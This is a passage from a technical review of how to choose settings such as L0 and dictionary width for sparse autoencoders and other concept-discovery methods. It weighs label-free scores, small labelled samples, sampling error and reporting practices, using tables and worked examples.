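Agreement between runs shows that a result is reproducible, but not that it is correct. K-means with one cluster finds the same centre in every run but cannot distinguish one concept from another. Ordinary PCA has no random starting weights, so repeated runs on the same data agree perfectly whatever the number of components.

UDR also does not penalise a model for missing some of the factors, and Duan and colleagues report that such models often score higher than those that find all of them. Stronger regularisation tends to give fewer but cleaner dimensions. A user who needs every factor should therefore also check the number of informative dimensions.

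In SAEs, the training loss can lead runs to the same wrong answer. The single-latent example in *Feature Hedging* has only one minimum, a mixture of "animal" and "dog", so every successful run should learn that mixture. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption, in which a general latent acquires exceptions, increases with training time. Agreement between runs does too, so two runs could become more alike while the latents in both acquire more exceptions. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the usual test may not suit the layers they studied.

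In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the link between agreement and correctness on synthetic activations. They created 16 data sets with between 3,072 and 12,288 features, which were equally common in some data sets and very unevenly distributed in others. They trained seven methods with three seeds each. Methods whose runs agreed more about directions also matched the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. For the latents' activations, the correlation was 0.99.

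This is strong evidence that agreement and correctness often go together, but it doesn't show that agreement can be used to choose a setting. The correlations pool different methods and data sets, so they could be high just because some data sets are hard for most methods. The TopK results that the paper lists in detail use the correct L0 of 60, so the experiment doesn't test whether agreement would reveal an L0 that is too low. Choi and colleagues note that agreement alone does not show that a method has found the true features.

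### Duplicates inflate agreement

Agreement between runs can rise because a method learns the same concept many times. Suppose two settings each produce ten latents. With the first, the latents represent ten different concepts, seven of which reappear in another run, so agreement is 70%. With the second, every run contains six copies of one concept and four other latents, two of which reappear. Agreement is then 80%, although only three distinct concepts are reproducible. One-to-one matching does not prevent this, because each of the six copies can match a different copy in the other run.

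Choi and colleagues found this effect while developing ConSDL, which replaces the SAE's encoder with sparse coding, a separate optimisation that finds the active latents for each input. They added refitting, which corrects the latents' activations for the shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty, and a penalty on similar latents that are active together. They tested these two additions separately on the image model CLIP and on Pythia-160M. Every dictionary had 12,288 latents, and agreement is the average similarity of latents matched one-to-one.

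| Version | Agreement on CLIP | Duplicates on CLIP | Agreement on Pythia | Duplicates on Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding alone | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0.29 | 2,144 |
| With refitting | **0.85** | 5,564 | **0.84** | 3,191 |
| With similarity penalty | 0.70 | 56 | 0.30 | 239 |
| With both | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

Anyone choosing by agreement would have left out the similarity penalty on both models. On CLIP, 45% of the latents in the chosen dictionary would have been duplicates. When Choi and colleagues removed duplicates before measuring agreement, the score fell for the version with refitting alone but stayed high for the version with both components.

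Users can count and remove near-identical latents within each run before comparing runs, which requires no labels. But they have to choose how similar two latents must be to be treated as duplicates. A strict threshold leaves some copies in, while a loose one may remove latents for separate but related concepts.

Fewer duplicates and more agreement do not guarantee better results on labelled concepts. ConSDL had the highest average agreement of the seven methods on real activations, but its sparse probing scores were mixed. With one latent on CLIP, it scored 0.52, compared with 0.49 for the best alternative. With five latents on DINOv2, another image model, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.54 for the best alternative.

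### Agreement favours a low L0 in TopK SAEs

Gerasimov and colleagues also varied L0 and the SAE design on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents throughout.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
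| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

For TopK, agreement is highest at the lowest L0 in the range, and reconstruction is best at the highest. Neither score peaks inside the range, so the setting a researcher chooses with either score depends on the range searched. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell as k increased on Pythia-160M. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

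This bias is a problem because an L0 that is too low makes latents mix features. Agreement also falls as the dictionary gets wider, so it favours narrow dictionaries, which encourage hedging. Counting stable latents instead of measuring their share partly corrects for width, because a wide dictionary may contain more stable latents even if their share is smaller. Counting does not correct for L0 on GPT-2, because the width was fixed and the number of stable TopK latents therefore fell with their share, from about 10,100 to 8,200.

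The decline in agreement as L0 rises could still be informative. If L0 is above its true value, many different sets of latents can fit the activations well, so runs with different seeds should learn different sets. But nobody has estimated the true L0 for this layer of GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues instead suggest that a lower k leaves less freedom for runs to differ, which would reduce disagreement whether or not the latents are correct. Training several seeds at many L0 values on synthetic activations would help to distinguish these explanations. Agreement could guide the choice of L0 if it peaked at the true value, but not if it kept rising as L0 fell below that value.

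JumpReLU shows much less of this bias, with 60% to 62% of its latents stable at each of the three L0 values. This makes agreement safer for comparing designs than for choosing a TopK SAE's L0. At 90.2% of variance explained, 60.2% of JumpReLU's latents were stable, compared with 49.9% of TopK's. JumpReLU had the higher L0, so its advantage does not come from a lower L0.

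## Other label-free scores and small labelled samples

Measuring agreement requires training several SAEs at every setting. Other label-free scores need only one SAE per setting, but each rests on an assumption about what correct concepts look like. A user who doubts those assumptions can label a small sample of the target data instead.

### Similarity between latent directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing L0 by how much the latents' directions overlap. For an SAE with h latents and decoder directions w₁ to w_h, decoder similarity is the mean absolute cosine over all pairs:

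$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|.$$

A wrong L0 makes latents mix features, and latents that contain a piece of the same feature point in more similar directions. Suppose the true features are perpendicular and two latents each contain an amount 0.3 of a common feature g:

$$w_i = \sqrt{1 - 0.3^2}\,f_i + 0.3\,g.$$

Their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, whereas the correct latents would have a cosine of 0. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative pieces from cancelling in the average.

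In the synthetic model with 50 features, the score was lowest at or near the best L0 for both widths tested, 50 latents and 25. The results were less clear in language models. On layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, the score had a distinct minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, it rose steeply at low L0 but was nearly flat at higher values, and its lowest point was somewhere in the flat region. In both models, the bend where the steep part begins was near an L0 of 200, where sparse probing performance also peaked. On Gemma's layer 12, the minimum was at about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU.

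In theory, the minimum is the better choice, but on Gemma's layer 5 the bend matched the probing results better. Labels therefore helped to show which part of the curve to use. Anyone who applies the bend rule to an unlabelled data set relies on a pattern from a few layers of two models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the score's minimum can be broad and that its match with probing is imperfect, especially at high L0. They consider the score better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0, particularly one that is too low, than at finding the best value. They recommend combining it with other evidence and think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

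The score also misses some errors. The directions (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2 are perpendicular, so they get a perfect score although both mix two features. Duplicates hardly affect the score either. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs of latents, so 10,000 identical pairs would raise the average by only 0.00002. And if a model represents "dog" and "cat" by similar directions, the correct latents for them will be similar too, so an incorrect dictionary may get the lowest score.

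Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried lowering L0 automatically during training until the score stopped improving. This worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The score is noisy and responds slowly to changes in L0, so the search can easily lower L0 too far, and an SAE may not recover from that. The search also has its own settings, including the starting L0 and the limits on each change.

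### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each activation, which latents are active and how strongly. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits. With a dictionary of D latents and B bits for each active latent's value, an approximate upper limit per activation is

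$$\mathrm{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

For example, a public SAE for GPT-2 has an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents. With 7 bits per value, its description length is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider an extreme SAE with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they multiplied the two bracketed terms that the formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. It also explains only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the two alternatives reconstruct them perfectly.

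At a fixed width, description length in this formula is proportional to L0, however bad the reconstruction is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore fix a tolerance for the reconstruction error first and compare only SAEs that meet it. A lower L0 then usually requires a wider dictionary, and the shortest description lies somewhere between the extremes. But SAEs of the same width with different L0 values usually differ in reconstruction, so, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, users cannot choose an L0 for a given width with this method. They can only choose among combinations of width and L0 that reconstruct about equally well, and they have to train many SAEs to find them.

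Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The latents of very sparse, wide SAEs resembled whole digits, while those of dense, narrow ones resembled small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. This result comes from one simple data set at one error tolerance, and a different tolerance might favour different latents. The researchers also judged the latents by eye.

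Description length does have a clear advantage over sparsity when it comes to feature splitting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two independent concepts each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE can represent them with two latents, or with three latents for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-latent version has a lower L0 (0.19 instead of 0.20), so a sparsity penalty favours it. To compare description lengths, add up the entropy of each latent, which is the average number of bits needed to say whether it is active:

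$$2H(0.10) = 0.938 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954.$$

The two-latent version has the shorter description. But if the concepts occur together in 8% of inputs, the three-latent version is shorter, at 0.685 bits, even if the model represents the two concepts separately. Description length therefore favours concise dictionaries, which may not match the model's features.

### Choosing the number of active latents for each input

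Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, try to remove L0 from the list of settings with top-AFA, an SAE that chooses the number of active latents separately for each input. By Pythagoras' theorem, if the latents' directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared length of an activation equals the sum of the squared latent values. Top-AFA therefore adds latents, strongest first, until their combined length matches the activation's. If an activation has length 5 and the strongest latents have values 4, 3 and 1, it keeps the first two, because 4² + 3² = 5².

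An SAE with more latents than dimensions cannot have perpendicular directions throughout. Lee and colleagues bound the resulting error using ε, the largest absolute cosine between any two of the h directions. For an activation z and its true latent values f,

$$\frac{\|z\|^2}{1 + \varepsilon(h-1)} \leq \|f\|^2 \leq \frac{\|z\|^2}{1 - \varepsilon(h-1)}.$$

The upper limit holds only if ε(h − 1) is below 1. For an SAE with 32,768 latents, ε would have to be below 0.00003. But 32,768 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions can't all have pairwise cosines below about 0.02, so the formula gives no upper limit for an SAE of this size. The approximation may still work in practice, because the overlaps can partly cancel out.

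Similar concepts that occur together can make the SAE activate too many latents. If two unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.5 and both latents have the value 1, the squared length of their sum is 3, instead of the 2 it would be if the directions were orthogonal. The SAE would then activate at least one more latent than it should.

Lee and colleagues report that top-AFA reconstructs activations about as well as leading TopK SAEs without tuning k. But good reconstruction does not show that the number of active latents is right, because mixed latents can reconstruct better than correct ones. The user also still has to choose the width and the weight of an added training loss term that rewards matching lengths. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that this weight may change the resulting L0, and that the L0 values seem to be much higher than most researchers consider practical.

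### Choosing by one score with a constraint

*Beyond the Hard Budget* chooses its penalty strength by monosemanticity while holding reconstruction steady. The monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that most strongly activate a latent are to one another, which assumes that images of one concept resemble each other as a whole. A latent for the colour blue could be perfectly consistent and still score low, because blue cars and blue birds have little else in common.

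A slightly wrong penalty strength would probably do little harm, because monosemanticity improved over a broad range of strengths. To check the result against labels, the researchers measured class purity, the share of the ImageNet images activating a latent that come from the most common class among them. For the image model CLIP at k = 32, one of their two penalties raised class purity from 0.220 to 0.278. The chosen strength was therefore better than no penalty by this measure, but the comparison doesn't show that it was the best strength. Class purity also shares some of the monosemanticity score's bias, since a latent for blue would score low on both.

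The same rule could not have chosen k. For CLIP on ImageNet without the extra penalty, raising k had opposite effects on the two quantities:

| k | Monosemanticity | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.498 | 77.5% |
| 64 | 0.464 | 82.4% |
| 128 | 0.424 | 87.3% |

The rule works for the penalty because the SAE without a penalty provides a natural standard for reconstruction. No such standard exists for k, so someone would have to decide how much reconstruction to give up for more consistent latents. The researchers instead report results at all three values of k and fix the width at 8,192.

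### Choosing by several diagnostics

*What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) applies SAEs to networks that each store images by learning the colour at every position. Nobody has a list of the concepts inside such a network, so the researchers could not tune on labels. They tried four widths from 1,024 to 8,192 and five values of k from 4 to 128, and compared the 20 combinations on four diagnostics:

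- how close the image stays to the original when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the network's activations
- how much of the variance in the activations the SAE explains
- what share of latents ever become active
- at what share of image positions an average latent is active

They chose a width of 4,096 and k = 32 because this combination did well on every diagnostic. Testing all the combinations was sensible because the effect of k depended on the width. For example, many latents died at widths of 4,096 and above when k was 16 or lower.

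The researchers chose the width using the last diagnostic. Reconstruction hardly improved beyond 2,048 latents, but wider SAEs had latents that were active in smaller parts of the image. Most of that reduction would occur whatever the latents represent, because if k of n latents are active at each position, the average latent is active at k/n of positions. With k = 32, this is 0.8% for 4,096 latents and 0.4% for 8,192. The argument for preferring 4,096 to 2,048 also seems to favour 8,192 over 4,096, so the chosen width depends partly on where the researchers decided to stop.

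The chosen setting may also not have transferred to all the networks in the study. In the sweep, at least 85% of latents were active at every layer, but in the later results for one of the two network types, 59% to 74% of latents were dead in the two deepest layers. This comparison holds only if both figures count dead latents in the same way. Repeating the diagnostics on the final networks takes little work because it requires no labels.

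### A hundred labelled images

With labels on the target data, researchers don't have to assume what good concepts look like in general. Labels also help them tell which random seeds worked well, which transferred settings cannot do. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested how many labels this takes for disentangling autoencoders.

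They used four data sets, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. For each labelled sample, they trained 36 models per method, using six settings and six seeds. They scored every model on the labelled images and compared the ranking with scores from 10,000 further images. They trained 23,040 models in total.

With 100 labels, rankings by MIG and DCI Disentanglement generally agreed well with the scores from the larger sample. SAP did much worse with 100 labels but improved considerably with 1,000. SAP trains classifiers to predict the factors, and on Cars3D the type of car has 183 possible values, so 100 images cannot include every type. The number of labels a user needs therefore depends on the metric.

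The labels did not have to be precise. Grouping each factor's values into at most five bins did not appear to reduce the agreement, and even improved it for SAP. Replacing 10% of the labels with random ones affected it only slightly. Labelling just two of the factors lowered it more, though it remained high. Locatello and colleagues advise labelling many factors roughly rather than a few exactly.

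This is good evidence that a small sample can identify good models when the data has a handful of factors and every image shows all of them. However, the agreement between rankings does not measure regret. SAEs are also a harder case, because a language model may have thousands of concepts, most of them absent from any given text. If a concept occurs in 1% of texts, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing no examples. The user then has to search for examples, perhaps by keyword, and may test only the most obvious cases.

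Locatello and colleagues also found that using 100 labels in the training objective gave better results than using them only to choose a model. The drawback for concept discovery is that training on labels pushes the model towards concepts the user already knows.

### How sampling error limits the choice

Suppose a user tests whether an SAE's latents can identify French texts, using n = 100 labelled texts that played no part in training the classifier. If the true accuracy p is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

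$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04.$$

The measured accuracy will therefore usually fall between 72% and 88%. Now suppose a second setting has a true accuracy of 85%. Testing both on the same texts makes the comparison more precise, because only the texts on which they disagree matter. If only the first is right on 5% of texts and only the second on 10%, the standard error of the difference is

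$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 + 0.10 - (0.10 - 0.05)^2}{100}} \approx 0.038.$$

With 100 texts, the true difference of 0.05 is only 1.3 standard errors, so the measured difference will often not be significant. The user would need about 230 texts for a measured difference of 0.05 to be significant at the 5% level.

But small samples are much more useful for choosing a setting than for proving that it is best, because the choice doesn't require a significant result. With 100 texts, the better setting comes out ahead about 90% of the time. The other setting is worse by 0.05, so the average regret is only about 0.005.

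Small labelled samples also give a poor estimate of how well the chosen setting will do. If 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the highest measured accuracy among them will average about 87%. Testing every setting on the same texts reduces this inflation but does not remove it. To get a fair estimate, the user needs a second labelled sample that was not used to choose the setting.

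Labelling more texts does not remove the effect of the training seed. Korznikov and colleagues measured how much sparse probing with one latent varies across seeds. If two settings are compared using one SAE each, that variation alone would give the difference a standard error of about 0.037, nearly the same as the error from having 100 labels. Someone choosing among SAEs that are already trained can ignore this, since the seed is part of what they are choosing, but someone who wants a setting for future SAEs should train SAEs with more seeds before labelling thousands of texts.

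### Known concepts and unknown ones

Even a large labelled sample covers only the concepts that somebody thought to label, while people use unsupervised methods largely to find others. Choosing settings on known concepts works if the same settings also recover the unknown ones. The experiment with two labelled factors offers some evidence that they do, because the test scores covered all the factors and agreement remained high. But those data sets have only a few factors, and a model that separates position from size may well separate colour too.

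The link is probably weaker for SAEs, because known and unknown concepts are likely to differ systematically. People tend to label common concepts, such as languages and professions. In the synthetic experiments, an L0 that was too high mainly damaged rare features, so tests using labels for common concepts could easily fail to detect it. Someone who relies on those tests to tune an SAE for finding rare, unexpected concepts might choose an L0 that damages the features for those concepts.

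A user can partly test for this by dividing the labelled concepts into two groups, choosing the setting on one group and scoring it on the other. A random division would make the test too easy, because both groups would contain similar concepts. Choosing on common concepts and scoring on rare ones, or going from broad concepts to specific ones, is closer to the real problem. If the setting does badly on the second group, the user has good reason not to trust it for unknown concepts. Some doubt remains even if it does well, because the second group also contains only concepts that people already knew how to label.

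## Reporting that lets others check whether settings transfer

A user who cannot label even a small sample has to rely on results published by other researchers, who often don't explain how they chose their settings. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked fifty randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on natural language processing. They found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% gave the range searched. Readers of most of these papers could copy a setting but could not tell how many alternatives it had beaten.

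Users of concept discovery need more information from a paper than users of supervised models do, because they have no labelled data to check a copied setting against. Someone who copies a poor setting for a supervised model will usually notice, because accuracy on their own labelled data will be low.

| What to report | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| The data, labels and score that chose the setting | Whether the test data influenced the choice, and how far the tuning data resembles the reader's own |
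| The full range tried and the tuning budget, for baselines too | Whether the best value was at the edge of the range, and whether one method won because it had more tuning |
| The score of every setting | Sensitivity, and the regret of settings the researchers did not choose |
| Several seeds per setting | Whether the differences are larger than chance |
| Scores on data sets left out of tuning, with the setting frozen | How much a transferred setting loses |
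| How well any label-free score tracked the labelled one | Whether the reader can use that score to tune again |
| Results on a small annotated sample of the target data | Whether the setting works on the data the paper is about |

### Which data chose the setting

Researchers in domain generalisation have a similar problem, because they train a classifier on several kinds of data, called domains, and want it to work on a new domain for which they have no labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. It also asks researchers to disclose any use of labels from the test domain and to limit how often they consult those labels.

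Their own experiments illustrate why. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label, to compare ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to ignore such clues. The table gives test-domain accuracy under three ways of choosing settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
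| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Training domains left out one at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM leads by almost 12 points if the researchers choose settings with labels from the test domain, but has no advantage if they use held-out images from the training domains. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites this loss of IRM's lead as a reason not to use the test data for selection. A paper that gave only the bottom row, without naming the data used to choose the settings, would mislead anyone who has no labels for the new domain.

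Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention an earlier proposal to choose settings on an external data set, much like tuning an SAE on a benchmark. They comment that its validity depends on how closely the two data sets are related. Readers can judge this only if a paper describes the tuning data, including the model and layer, the kind of text or images, and how many concepts have labels and how common they are. The paper should also name the score used to choose the settings, because sparse probing and RAVEL, for example, can favour different widths.

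### How much tuning each method had

Dodge and colleagues found that the better of two methods can depend on how many settings researchers try. On a five-way sentiment task, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy when they tried up to about ten settings, and a neural network did better when they tried more. When they re-ran four models from an earlier paper, matching the published scores took between 2 and 20 settings, depending on the model, and trying many settings produced substantially higher scores.

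Their proposed remedy is to report the expected best score for every budget, which requires no new training if the settings were drawn at random. Let P̂(V ≤ v) be the share of tried settings that scored at most v. The expected best score among n settings is then

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four settings score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If settings are drawn at random with replacement, the expected best score is 0.65 with a budget of one run and about 0.71 with two. A paper that reports only the 0.8 overstates the score that someone limited to one or two runs should expect.

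Papers also need to report how they tuned their baselines. *Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Time Series Classification* (2021) reports tuning each deep learning model for 100 GPU hours on each data set. But Dodge and colleagues point out that equal budgets do not guarantee a fair comparison, because years of experience may have narrowed the search range for a familiar method. Reporting the ranges at least lets readers look for such differences.

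The number of options can be very large in unsupervised work, where data cleaning and the choice of method also affect the result. Chang and colleagues advise researchers to plan these choices before the analysis and to document and justify them afterwards. In their example, which clusters stars by chemical composition, they list every option under consideration: three sets of chemical elements, two ways to fill in missing values, 12 ways to reduce the number of dimensions, seven clustering configurations and 29 possible numbers of clusters. That makes 14,616 combinations, before counting the alternative rules for excluding unreliable measurements. With so many options, some combination could easily look good by chance, and readers need the full list to take this into account.

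### Why one search is not enough

Training several seeds at each setting shows how much individual scores vary, but the best score may also depend on which settings the search happened to try. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, then repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits. Their error bars therefore include variation from the search as well.

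This kind of luck can be substantial. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) reports the accuracy of a method called MMD on DomainNet, a large image collection. It was 39.4% ± 0.8 points when settings were chosen using held-out images from the training domains, but 23.4% ± 9.4 points when they were chosen using whole domains left out of training. A single search under the second rule could have made MMD look either competitive or very poor.

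Publishing the trained models lets others check more than a table of results would. Chanin released the code and the trained SAEs from his audit of SAEBench. Other researchers can use these SAEs to test a new metric without training their own, or run them on their own text to see whether the ranking changes. Running them on new text tests the choice between finished SAEs, but not whether a new SAE trained on that text with the same settings would do well. The SAEs in this collection that were trained on language-model activations also all come from one layer of one model, Gemma-2-2b.

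### A transfer table, worked out

The following example of full reporting uses invented numbers. Researchers have a clustering method with one setting, the number of concepts, and three annotated data sets: A contains synthetic shapes, B animal photographs and C street scenes. They train the method on each data set with four values of the setting and five seeds per value, and report the average scores.

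| Number of concepts | Score on A (invented) | Score on B (invented) | Score on C (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **0.82** | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.74 | **0.69** | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.64 | **0.63** |

The transfer table shows the regret of each data set's best setting on every data set, meaning how far the setting's score falls below the best score there. Someone who tunes on A chooses 10 concepts, which scores 0.41 on C. The best score on C is 0.63, so the regret is 0.22.

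| Data used for tuning | Regret on A (invented) | Regret on B (invented) | Regret on C (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.08 | 0 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The two other data sets | 0.08 | 0 | 0.11 |
| None (random setting) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The fourth row uses the setting with the highest average score on the two data sets not being tested. For C, this is 25 concepts, based on A and B. The last row gives the average regret of picking one of the four settings at random.

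Tuning on A is worse than picking a setting at random for both other data sets, while tuning on B works quite well for C. A user with unlabelled street scenes therefore has reason to prefer a setting tuned on animal photographs to one tuned on synthetic shapes. Tuning on one data set and testing on another gives an average regret of 0.13 over the six combinations. Tuning on two and testing on the third reduces this to 0.06.

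Next comes the comparison with chance. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds. The difference between two five-seed averages then has a standard error of

$$0.03\sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} \approx 0.019.$$

With so few seeds, a difference has to be at least about 0.04 to be significant at the 5% level. The regrets of 0.08 and above clearly exceed this threshold. The regret of 0.05 is only just above it, and the 0.03 from B to C could be due to chance.

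Measured regret is also biased upward, because the best of several noisy averages is usually slightly better than that setting's true performance. Even if all four settings were equally good, the measured regret would average about 0.014. Researchers can avoid this bias by using some seeds to find the best setting and the others to measure the regret, although the resulting estimate tends to be slightly too low.

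Noise can also affect which setting the researchers transfer. On A, 10 concepts beats 25 by only 0.02, so other seeds might have reversed the order. Transferring 25 concepts would have reduced the regret from 0.11 to 0.03 on B and from 0.22 to 0.11 on C. Readers can see this only from the full table of scores.

The same scores show the effect of a larger tuning budget. If the researchers try n of the four settings on A and keep the best, the expected scores are as follows.

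| Settings tried on A | Expected score on A (invented) | Expected score on C (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Every additional setting tried on A lowers the expected score on C. A budget curve for the benchmark alone would make it look as if more tuning could only help or make no difference.

### The same method with only the diagonal

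Now suppose that the researchers tune separately on each data set and report only the best scores, 0.82, 0.69 and 0.63. These are the diagonal entries of the transfer table, where regret is zero by definition. The method appears to work on synthetic shapes, animals and street scenes, but a reader cannot tell from these scores that the setting for shapes would score 0.41 on street scenes.

The diagonal can also favour the wrong method for people who have to copy a setting from another data set. Suppose a competitor's best scores are 0.76, 0.65 and 0.59, and its score never drops by more than 0.02 when it uses settings tuned on another data set. It averages 0.67 on the diagonal, below the first method's 0.71, but at least 0.65 with transferred settings, above the first method's 0.59. The first method is still the better choice for people who can tune on labels.

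Listing the best setting for each data set would help a little, because readers would see that it ranges from 10 to 100. But they still could not tell whether this variation matters. If scores are nearly flat across settings, the best value can vary widely and using a different one will still lower the score very little.

### A real comparison of one global setting

*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on factual text generation, comes close to this kind of reporting. It presents DESCAPE, a method that changes how a language model chooses its next word. DESCAPE estimates how strongly a certain group of layers supports each candidate word and penalises candidates with unusually high estimates, because such spikes are more common in false statements. It is not a concept-discovery method, and its regret is easy to measure because its benchmarks have known answers.

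Two of its settings are the strength of the penalty and the threshold at which it begins. Ryu and colleagues tried three values of each on three models and three benchmarks, using samples of 300 questions. They compared the best of the nine combinations in each case with the single global setting from their main experiments. The table shows by how many percentage points the global setting fell short of the best combination.

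| Model | TruthfulQA | FreshQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.50 | 5.50 | 4.16 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.17 |

The loss is at most 1.5 points in seven of the nine cases, and Ryu and colleagues fairly conclude that the setting transfers reasonably well, but the two exceptions matter. In their main results for Llama-3.1, DESCAPE beat ordinary generation by only 0.2 points on FreshQA and 1.0 point on TriviaQA, and the regret in the smaller samples is several times larger. Reports should therefore compare regret with a method's advantage over the alternatives as well as with noise.

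With 300 questions, an accuracy of about 35% has a standard error of almost 3 points, although comparing settings on the same questions reduces the uncertainty. Picking the best of nine combinations on those same questions also inflates the measured regret. The small gaps may therefore be due to chance.

The global setting is in the middle of the three-by-three grid. It tied for the best score in one case, but the paper lists a combination on the edge of the grid as best in all nine cases. This is only weak evidence that better values lie outside the grid. Eight of the nine combinations are on the edge, so nine random picks would all miss the middle about 35% of the time.

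If the paper listed all 81 scores for each case, instead of only the best score and the global setting's score, readers could calculate the regret of tuning on any one model and benchmark and testing on another. The paper's more detailed sensitivity plots cover Llama-3.1 on TruthfulQA, where the global setting loses only half a point. If that case influenced the choice of the global setting, it should not count as evidence of transfer.

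Tuning budgets matter when interpreting baseline results. Ryu and colleagues ran four competing methods with default settings. One of them, END, scored 13.8% on the strict version of FreshQA with Llama-3.1, compared with 30.0% for ordinary generation. This comparison does not show whether END is bad at the task or its defaults do not suit the model.

### Leaving data sets out of tuning

A held-out data set gives a fair test only if the researchers freeze the setting before they see its labels. They should also freeze the details of the evaluation, such as how many latents a probe may use, because changing these can change which setting scores best.

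Researchers in domain generalisation also leave data out to choose settings. For each candidate setting, they leave out one training domain at a time, train on the rest and score the result on the missing domain. They keep the setting with the best average and retrain on all training domains. In the experiments of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, this worked less well than choosing settings on held-out images from the training domains. Ordinary training averaged 63.8% over seven data sets when they used left-out domains and 67.0% when they used held-out images.

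Most of this gap comes from Colored MNIST. Without it, the averages are 68.7% and 69.5%. *OoD-Bench* (2021) notes that Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so leaving one out greatly reduces the training data. A low score there may be due more to this loss of data than to tuning across domains.

*OoD-Bench* instead chooses settings on a data set that differs from both the training data and the test data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* tests a similar rule. In some of its experiments, the strength of a misleading correlation in the selection data falls between its strengths in the training and test data. Researchers in concept discovery could likewise develop a method on one data set, choose its settings on a second and test it on a third.

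Chang and colleagues describe a test that needs no labels. Researchers split the data in two before any other step and cluster each part separately with the same setting. They train a classifier to predict the clusters in the first part, apply it to the second, and check whether its predictions match the clusters found there. This can reveal a setting whose clusters do not reappear in new data. But a random split gives two parts of the same kind, so the test provides little evidence about transfer to different data. As with agreement between training runs, a setting that puts all the data in one cluster would get a perfect score. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no clear standard for a good score.

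### Evidence for label-free scores

If a paper recommends a label-free score, it should report how well that score agrees with labels on each annotated data set, and the regret from choosing settings by it. One pooled correlation is not enough, because agreement can vary widely. Chanin found that the rank correlation between SCR and the match with true features ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across plausible versions of one synthetic model. SCR uses labels, but a label-free score could be just as unstable.

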